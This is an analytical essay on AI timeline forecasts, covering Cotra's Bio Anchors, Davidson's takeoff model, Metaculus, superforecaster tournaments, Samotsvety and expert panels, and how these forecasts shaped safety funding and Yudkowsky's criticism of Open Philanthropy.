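In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist. If AI systems that can do AI research arrive first and speed up the field tenfold, the same work takes one year.

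The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would be slow and expensive. A model that mainly writes code for AI experiments might not need that ability. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

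She also made smaller changes. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research than her trend lines had implied, and she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. By the arithmetic above, that last correction moves her forecast about two years earlier.

Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgment. Large revisions would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to revise her timelines too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short. The same social influences can affect a model's inputs and survey answers, but readers of a model can at least see which inputs changed.

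Tom Davidson's next model, published in 2023, added a feedback loop missing from Bio Anchors, in which AI systems take over parts of AI research and speed up the development of better ones. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defined AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

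Alexander says the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Davidson's date as 2040. Both 2043 and 2040 are earlier than every published median for HLMI from the AI Impacts surveys, including the median of 2047 that researchers gave later in 2023.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 once the observed growth rates replace the old ones. In Crox's calculation, however, the new rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation would take several thousand times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed.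 Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data.

By the end of 2025, some modelers had stopped basing their estimates on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which the team considers better evidence of how much computation AGI needs. The team also sets the surveys aside, for reasons similar to Karnofsky's and Todd's.

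The new method still depends on the modelers' judgment. Between April and December 2025, the team moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it improved how it modeled AI speeding up AI research, and less because of new evidence about AI. Changing a model's equations can shift its date by years, compared with the decades that a survey date can shift when a question is reworded.

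### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with coming fairly close on spending and chip prices. They didn't account for companies training models for longer, but their larger mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. They expected better algorithms to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but by Epoch AI's figures it became three times as effective each year.

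The simple model gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. With 3.6-fold growth, the gap closes in 2042. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings that date forward to about 2033, while correcting only the growth in physical computation brings it to about 2038.

Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the model that had started the deep learning boom in 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but had no such target for a transformative model. She said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that some readers might reasonably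 shorten the halving time instead.

The main problem was less her adjustment than the use of AlexNet's performance as a yardstick. Even without it, halving every 16 months means a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, far below three. AlexNet's performance had become an easy target by 2019. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and frontier companies work on hard ones.

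Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, described the same effect in chess, in a comment that Alexander quotes. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore matters more by the 1995 standard. But nobody could have reached the 2015 standard by running the old software on more machines, so software looks far more important by that standard. Cotra's source had measured progress against the earlier standard, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do something new needs to measure it against the later one.

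When Cotra published her 2022 update, a reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it was doubling every year.

### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can't estimate how much a computer will need from how much a brain uses. He added that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts of power.

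Karnofsky replied that he would take power consumption seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if machines had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. Computation did have such a record. This is a fair answer to the comparison with watts, but it supports a weaker claim than the anchors require, because performance can rise steadily with computation without reaching human level at any particular multiple of the brain's computation.

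Yudkowsky also expected new approaches to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model allowed for methods that improved steadily, but Yudkowsky thought AGI would come from a method that nobody yet knew. New approaches can also delay AI. Moravec's forecast of 2010 had failed because he didn't foresee how much computation training would take. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought new approaches would mostly make AI arrive sooner. He gave no probabilities, though he said his median seemed to fall well before 2050.

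In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the skeptics' complaints. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra had estimated, and he agreed that data or research talent could hold AI back even when computation was plentiful. He used the model to judge which probabilities were defensible. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 below 10% or above 50%. He considered the defensible range to be 25% to 75% for 2060 and one third to 90% for 2100.

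These bounds are harder to refute than a date, but they still depend on the growth rates. At 3.6-fold growth a year from 2020, effective compute reaches about 10³² FLOP by 2036, enough for only the short-horizon anchor. At 10.7-fold growth a year, if it lasted that long, effective compute would exceed 10³⁹ FLOP, beyond even the long-horizon anchor. Karnofsky's lower limit for 2036 would easily hold at the faster rate, but his upper limit would not, because he based it partly on the compute for long-horizon training still being out of reach.

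Karnofsky had also made his own estimate more cautious. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most subjects he would put the probability of such a claim at 60% to 65%. He said 50% because he thought a claim this large carried a burden of proof. Cotra had likewise lowered her estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress. Both adjustments were reasonable, but they pushed the forecast later.

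Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper. With cheap enough computation, even simulating evolution becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this criticism fails because AI seems likely to arrive before the trend in chips ends. But Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and that her forecast for algorithms, which turned out to be the weak point, rested on a single paper.

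Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that Bio Anchors was too confident because it treated chip prices and algorithmic progress as fixed trends instead of using ranges. If Cotra had given a 25% chance to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that alone would have produced a 25% chance of closing the gap by 2032 in the simple version of the model. The actual model gave about 10%. The criticism could have changed how funders planned, since the missing uncertainty mattered more than a late median to anyone concerned mainly with the early tail.

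In 2026, Alexander was mostly sympathetic to Cotra's model. Progress had come from more computation, as she had assumed, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. The high and low anchors roughly canceled out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. He wrote that her model would have given about the dates people were discussing in 2026 if two growth rates had been corrected.

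One reply to his review called this far too generous. A chain of rough estimates works when each is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel, and five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. It fails when the forecaster doesn't understand one of the steps. The critic thought that a method that included the computation of prehistoric worms no longer had anything to do with its subject, and that averaging it with better anchors only hid the problem. The critic also thought Alexander had overlooked a change of approach that Cotra had not modeled. Recent systems had improved a great deal by computing for longer while they answered. A commenter objected that this gain soon becomes expensive and matters less than the many powers of ten gained in training.

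The critic is right that canceling errors don't vindicate the anchors. But the same gap of twelve powers of ten closes around 2032 at the observed rate of growth, so the anchors didn't make the date late. Alexander's defense is weak for a different reason, which is that he judges the corrected model partly by its match with opinion in 2026. That opinion is another forecast, made by people who had read Cotra and Davidson. The model had matched researchers' opinion just as well in 2020.

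### How Epoch AI ranked the forecasts

In January 2023, before Davidson's new model appeared, Epoch AI published its literature review of AI timelines. Eight staff members rated five models by how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and separately rated five judgment-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought the forecasters were. The weights in each group add up to about 1, so a model's weight can't be compared directly with a forecaster's.

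| Forecast | Type | 50% date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Model | 2052 | 0.50 |
| *Semi-informative Priors* | Model | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | Model | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Pace of past AI discoveries | Model | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Simulating a human brain | Model | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 2039 | 0.23 |
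| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | Judgment | 2060 | 0.12 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | Judgment | 2059 | 0.08 |

Bio Anchors ranked first among the models. The researcher survey ranked last among the judgment-based forecasts, with one staff member giving it a weight of 0.01 and another 0.18. The review suggests that this disagreement came partly from doubts about the survey's method, since it was the only forecast with self-selected respondents.

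The raters were not neutral about compute models, since they worked for an organization that measures trends in computation and later built the interactive version of Davidson's model. Some of the forecasts also relied on the same sources. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of Bio Anchors, and Karnofsky had drawn on both her model and the survey, so the ten rows contain far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

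A funder who preferred models to surveys got an earlier date only by choosing Bio Anchors over the other models. Epoch AI's weighted average of the five models reached a 50% probability in 2089, thirty years after the researchers' median. The weighted average of the judgment-based forecasts reached 50% in 2045, and the forecasters the staff trusted most, Samotsvety and Metaculus users, gave earlier dates for AGI than both Bio Anchors and the researchers.

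## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and expert panels

Epoch AI's staff rated the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts highest among those based on judgment. These forecasts come from people who built their records mostly on short-range questions about politics, economics and technology. They appealed to people who agreed with Karnofsky and Todd that building AI doesn't make a person good at predicting when it will arrive. Todd's review for 80,000 Hours presented them as a source of forecasting expertise instead of AI expertise. But skilled forecasters disagreed with one another by decades.

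### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast. On a question about a date, each user distributes probability across the possible years, and the site averages everyone's latest forecast into one curve, the Community Prediction. AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves in much the same way but weights them equally. Metaculus gives newer forecasts so much more weight that, on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them can shift the result substantially by updating. On the AGI question, which has about 1,900 forecasters, about 44 active users could do this.

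Metaculus also scores its users once the answer to a question is known. The crowd scores well, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes results from 2026 in which Metaculus's professional forecasters were well ahead of the Community Prediction.

Metaculus' AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on August 23, 2020. It asks when someone will announce a single system that meets four requirements. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, the system must pass a Turing test, assemble a model kit of a Ferrari racing car, and do well on a broad academic exam and a set of programming problems. In the Turing test, judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, this test lasts two hours and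 the judges can send pictures and audio as well as text.

Todd thinks this definition is both too strict and too lax. A machine that could do most remote jobs would fail if it couldn't handle small plastic parts. But a machine might pass all four tests and still be unable to manage a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. Those abilities matter much more to a funder worried about AI speeding up research.

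Metaculus users seem to expect AGI to have large economic effects. They forecast that five years after AGI, only 39.7% of Americans of working age or older will have a job, compared with about 60% now, and that the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year. However, only 28 people answered the jobs question and 35 the growth question, compared with 1,900 who answered the question about when AGI will arrive.

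### From fifty years away to four

The table tracks the date by which the Community Prediction reached 50%. The April 2022 figure comes from a reader's answer to the Effective Altruism Forum question *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*.

| When | 50% chance by | 25% and 75% dates | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
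| April 2022 | 2045 | 2032 and 2067 | 23 | Forum reader |
| October 2022 | 2040 | | 18 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 and April 2043 | 7 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 | 5 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | August 2033 | | 8 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | | 7 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 | Metaculus |
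| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 | 4 | Metaculus |

Todd wrote that over four years the estimate had fallen from 50 years to five. By the site's own figures, it was still seven years in December 2024 and reached five in February 2025.

The date then slipped by more than three years during 2025 and came most of the way back in 2026. The AI 2027 team, whose members include Samotsvety's co-founder Eli Lifland, also moved its dates later during 2025. It then moved them about a year and a half earlier in the first months of 2026 because coding agents had improved faster than it expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Metaculus users probably follow the same model releases and read the same blogs as the team, so the two forecasts are not independent.

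The median was nearly the same in late 2026 as in February 2025, but the users now considered an early arrival less likely. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, while the later forecast didn't reach 25% until March 2028.

Forecasting platforms had an advantage over surveys because they updated continuously. By October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the Metaculus forecast had dropped to 2040, while the researchers' date for HLMI barely moved until their 2023 survey. An adviser who watched Metaculus saw expectations change about a year before the change appeared in the survey.

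However, the size of the fall counts against the forecasters. People who have already taken account of the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they expect to move to an earlier date, they should do so now. A forecast that moves forty years earlier in less than five years suggests that the forecasters were either badly surprised several times or slow to absorb what they knew.

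Some of the fall may also reflect a change in who was forecasting. The forum reader who quoted the April 2022 figures warned that recent events had drawn in new forecasters. Because Metaculus weights new forecasts heavily, enthusiastic newcomers could bring the date forward even if existing users didn't change their minds. Todd also thought Metaculus users were unusually interested in AI.

The scored record is also limited evidence about AGI forecasts, because it covers settled questions, mostly about the near future, and nobody can score the AGI question until AGI arrives. In a footnote to the forecasts in Samotsvety (2022), Lifland gave a different reason for putting little weight on Metaculus's AI forecasts. He argued that the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on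 AI risk.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. They refined their forecasts in teams, over four stages, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the institute used reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

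Only a minority of the 169 XPT participants forecast when advanced AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2060 from 32 to 34 superforecasters, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 for the 23 or 24 experts who answered, and also for the nine of them who specialized in AI.

Todd's table describes this as the Metaculus definition, but the tournament had replaced the model car with a video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system had to learn in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The game should be easier because it needs no robot, yet the superforecasters gave a later date than Metaculus users did.

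Participants also forecast when Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2013 survey with Müller, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The five AI specialists who answered put it at 9% by 2030 and 46% by 2050.

During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' grew by 35%. Persuasion could explain why the superforecasters converged, but so could reciprocal scoring, which gives a forecaster who expects the others to say 2060 a reason to say it too.

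The superforecasters were no more consistent than AI researchers when the wording changed. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labor entirely, or would transform the world as much as if it could. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by the same year, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year. Those who had earlier forecast when advanced AI would arrive had expected it by 2060. The later survey offered no reward for accuracy, so they may have answered less carefully. Still, a writer who dismisses researchers' forecasts because they put full automation so long after HLMI has the same reason to dismiss those of superforecasters.

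### Bio Anchors with the superforecasters' numbers

Several tournament questions covered inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found that the superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on the price of hardware, how much a company would spend and progress in algorithms. The institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model but kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required. This lowered the chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2050 from about 46% to 20%, and moved the median to about 2080.

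In the simple version of the model, where effective compute has to grow by twelve powers of ten from 2020, a date of 2080 implies growth of about

10^(12/60) ≈ 1.6

times a year, compared with 2.5 times under Cotra's trends.

The institute warned against treating 2080 as the superforecasters' own view, because they had supplied only some of the inputs and had not endorsed the model. But the exercise shows that they disagreed with Cotra partly about ordinary economic quantities, such as chip prices and corporate budgets. A funder could have investigated these without deciding whether to trust anyone's intuition about AGI.

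### Samotsvety's earlier dates

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They invited people with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. They also found some members through social connections, which Lifland said tilted the group toward effective altruism. Only a few members have superforecaster status, although Todd called the group superforecasters.

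The group published its first AGI forecast in September 2022, after the FTX Foundation, an effective altruist funder, asked for one. Eleven members gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. To combine them, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, a method Adamczewski had been unable to use on the researcher survey.

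Four months later, Epoch AI asked for an updated forecast to include in its literature review, and eight Samotsvety members met on January 21, 2023. Samotsvety (2023) reported a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 (Todd quoted 28%), 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The dates by which individual members gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

The group's estimate of the chance by late 2042 had risen from 32% to roughly 50%. The group attributed this to spending more time on the question and to experience with the newest systems. Some members still gave weight to arguments like Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors*, but the group had shifted toward imagining AI progress year by year, including a possible slowdown or war over Taiwan.

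The definition of AGI had also become easier to meet, though the group did not list this among its reasons. In September AGI meant AI that could replace human labor or have an equally profound effect, but in January it meant AI that could pass a Turing test against a well-informed person. Members had instructions to apply this test "in spirit", which may have kept some of them closer to the older meaning.

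### Why the two groups disagreed

The easier definition cannot explain the gap between Samotsvety and the tournament, because the superforecasters' follow-up survey used almost the same wording as Samotsvety's September 2022 forecast. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI could replace human labor by 2070, while Samotsvety gave 32% by 2042.

Samotsvety and the tournament's forecasters also disagreed about the danger from AI. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI taking over by 2100, while the tournament's forecasters gave about a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The reader asked how much weight to give Samotsvety's timelines given this difference.

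Ties to effective altruism account for little of the difference in dates. Lifland calculated separate figures for the five Samotsvety members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. They gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, the latter slightly higher than the whole group's figure. Five people are too few to measure the effect well, but their answers are much closer to the rest of Samotsvety's than to the tournament's.

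The groups had prepared differently. Most Samotsvety members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five members had some background in AI. The tournament's participants had four months for 172 questions on subjects as varied as bioweapons and carbon capture. Some teams knew the case for early dates and cited Bio Anchors and Karnofsky.

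Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and adjust from there, which works well for elections and wars. Some in the tournament objected that the case for AI arriving early relied too heavily on the recent past. Samotsvety moved in the opposite direction, toward year-by-year reasoning. When a technology has no close precedent, careful forecasters who trust different methods can reach very different dates, and their accuracy on twelve-month questions doesn't show who is right.

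Self-selection makes the effect of preparation hard to judge. Samotsvety warned that the members who joined the exercise might have been those who thought AI was important. Weeks of reading about AI risk could have corrected their views, or they could have done the reading because they already leaned that way. Lifland's ranking of whom to trust has the same problem. He put people with good judgment who had spent "a ton of time" on AI risk first, Samotsvety second and other superforecasters third, but admitted a bias in favor of his own group.

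### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), was designed to follow the same people over time. It began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. The institute chose 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population.

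A panel shows changes of opinion more reliably than Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys because it asks the same people each time. When a new sample gives a different date, the change may only reflect who replied.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April–May 2026 survey wave, in which the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

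Because the forecast assumes the event happens this century, its median of 2050 is earlier than an ordinary median would be. If the chance of the event happening this century is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the experts' 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. Waiting for most of a panel to agree could also add a delay, since people may argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

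There are no 2025 AGI dates to compare with these, but the institute did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040. It used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose the most, although about three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

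### The dispute over the scenario question

The first wave described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In November 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow world was very advanced. In that world, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose.

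One of the report's authors replied, speaking personally, that the question asked for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought the slow world had already arrived. The author agreed that the report should have mentioned "best matching" when it gave the results. The reply answers the complaint that an option was missing, but the label "slow" may still have changed what respondents thought of as normal progress. The question had no version without the label to test that.

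The critic's other, more serious objection was that the institute had reported predicted shares of a panel as probabilities. The institute said experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the question had asked what share of panelists would pick each scenario in 2030. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. Similarly, an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

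The author defended predictions about the panel's own vote, partly because they let the institute reward accuracy on questions that no outside statistic can settle. After a second critic raised the same point, the institute reworded the result in the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A donor who had used 23% as the chance of rapid progress in an expected-value calculation would have relied on an estimate that nobody had given. The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

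### Skill, news or a different crowd

Metaculus still gave earlier dates than surveys in 2022 and 2026, when everyone forecast at about the same time, which suggests that newer information wasn't the main reason for the gap.

| Group | 50% date given in 2022 or January 2023 | 50% date given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 2040 | 2030 |
| Samotsvety | 2041 | |
| The institute's experts | 2046 | 2050, if before 2100 |
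| The institute's superforecasters | 2060 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts researchers | 2060 | |

The Metaculus date was 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' in 2022 and 17 years earlier in 2026. The panel's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it covers every non-physical occupation, but the Metaculus definition also requires a robot, which should make its date later. News explains why the Metaculus date moved between survey waves, but most of the gap at any one time must come from who was forecasting and what they were asked.

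The evidence for superior skill is weak. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on those questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but a survey of researchers can also take a median.

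The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. People who follow AI closely have also made good short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts by such a group. The group's median forecast was 40% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, where the actual result was 40.7%, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

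These results support giving Metaculus some weight, but for nearly the opposite of the reason advisers gave. Advisers valued its users' general forecasting skill and saw their interest in AI as a source of bias. On the AI questions scored so far, knowledge of AI has helped more than a good forecasting record on other subjects. It is still unknown whether that knowledge helps in predicting a date decades away, and people interested in AI may be overconfident as well as knowledgeable.

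A funder's choice of forecasters mattered most in the early tail of the forecasts. The surveys' two milestones were only ten years apart there, but the skilled forecasters disagreed much more about the near future. Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by then. Karnofsky's claim of at least a 10% chance by 2036 would have looked cautious beside Samotsvety's forecast, but somewhat high beside that of the superforecasters, who gave advanced AI only a 5% chance by 2035.

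## How far grants and career advice depended on the median

A timeline forecast gives the chance that AI will arrive in each period, but a funder also has to ask how much a grant would achieve in each case. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Let pᵢ be the probability that transformative AI arrives in period *i*, and let Lᵢ be the leverage of money spent today if it does. With three periods, the weight that period *i* should have in the funder's plans is

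wᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃).

Suppose a dollar given today does a certain amount of good if AI arrives after 2060, twice as much if it arrives between 2036 and 2060, and ten times as much if it arrives before 2036. These ratios are illustrative, but their order follows from a common argument. If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so today's dollar will be a larger share of all the money spent on preparing. If it arrives late, people who know far more will do most of the work.

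| Chance before 2036 | Chance 2036–2060 | Chance after 2060 | Weight before 2036 | Weight 2036–2060 | Weight after 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 48% | 19% | 33% |

The forecasts in the top two rows have the same median, 2060. The one that starts with 10% matches Karnofsky's 2021 estimate, if his "more than 10%" by 2036 means exactly 10%. The one that starts with 20% matches his reading of the 2016 survey. A funder who took the survey at face value would have given early arrival about 50% more weight than one who used Karnofsky's minimum. In the bottom row, the median is later than 2060, but the weight on early arrival rises slightly because the probability has moved to the period when today's money does the least good.

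Leverage also differs between projects. A grant to advise governments now might produce 10, 2 and 1 units of good in the three periods, and a doctoral scholarship 1, 4 and 2, because the student needs years to become useful. With a 10% chance of arrival before 2036 and a median of 2060, the scholarship is better on average, at 2.7 units against 2.3. If the early chance rises to 20% and the median stays the same, the policy grant is better, at 3.1 units against 2.4. With the bottom row's forecast, the scholarship is better again.

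The early tail deserves extra weight only if early arrival gives a donor more leverage. With equal leverage in all three periods, a 10% chance gets 10% of the weight. If 2036 is too soon for a grant to help at all, the funder should ignore that period however likely it is. In the top row, early arrival outweighs the other two periods combined only if its leverage is above 13. Timeline forecasts don't include leverage, so two funders who agree on every date can still disagree about what to fund.

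### Yudkowsky's charge

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Bio Anchors was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky (2025) wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he believed Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had arrived at bad timelines through bad reasoning, and that these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones.

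He took Cotra's 2020 median estimate, that AI was 30 years away, as the organization's position, and recalled that most leaders who disagreed with her expected AI even later. He also recalled staff telling him in person that her views and Carlsmith's would affect the chances of funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Carlsmith had put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

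Yudkowsky posted the charge so that insiders could refute it. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had real power over substantial funding or over what Open Philanthropy promoted. He would not count tolerance of internal dissent or public statements that conceded a 10% chance by 2036, and he considered those statements part of the harm. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers headed for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink within a week.

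An organization can hold a median estimate of 2050 and still spend most of its safety money on the chance of an earlier date. Supporting the charge therefore requires evidence that Open Philanthropy's grants depended on its median, as well as evidence of what it believed.

### What people around Open Philanthropy believed

In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take*, a former grantee with some inside knowledge agreed with Yudkowsky that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized the organization's views around 2020. The commenter disagreed with him about nearly everything else. The surviving copy has no names on the comments, but this one appears to be by Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and now works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind.

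In a reply to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill said he thought people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. He remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that AGI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill said he had been wrong about timelines, but that people should not take his views as representative of Oxford's.

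Ord had better evidence because he had kept the numbers. In 2017 he asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, though not Bostrom, to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord was one of the three who said 2034. Eight people at one institute are a small sample, and they controlled little money, but their dates are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of Oxford.

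In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord based his one in ten risk from AI on the expert community's one in two chance of AI outperforming people within a century. Someone with a median of 2034, as Ord had in 2017, would normally give a much higher chance than that. At 90%, with the same one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive, the risk would have been 18%. He may have changed his mind by 2020, or preferred a starting point that readers could check.

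Funders and advisers may often have been cautious in public. One commenter on LessWrong described a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that outsiders would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. Nobody can check this account, but if it is accurate, the published reports of those years are a poor guide to what the advisers thought.

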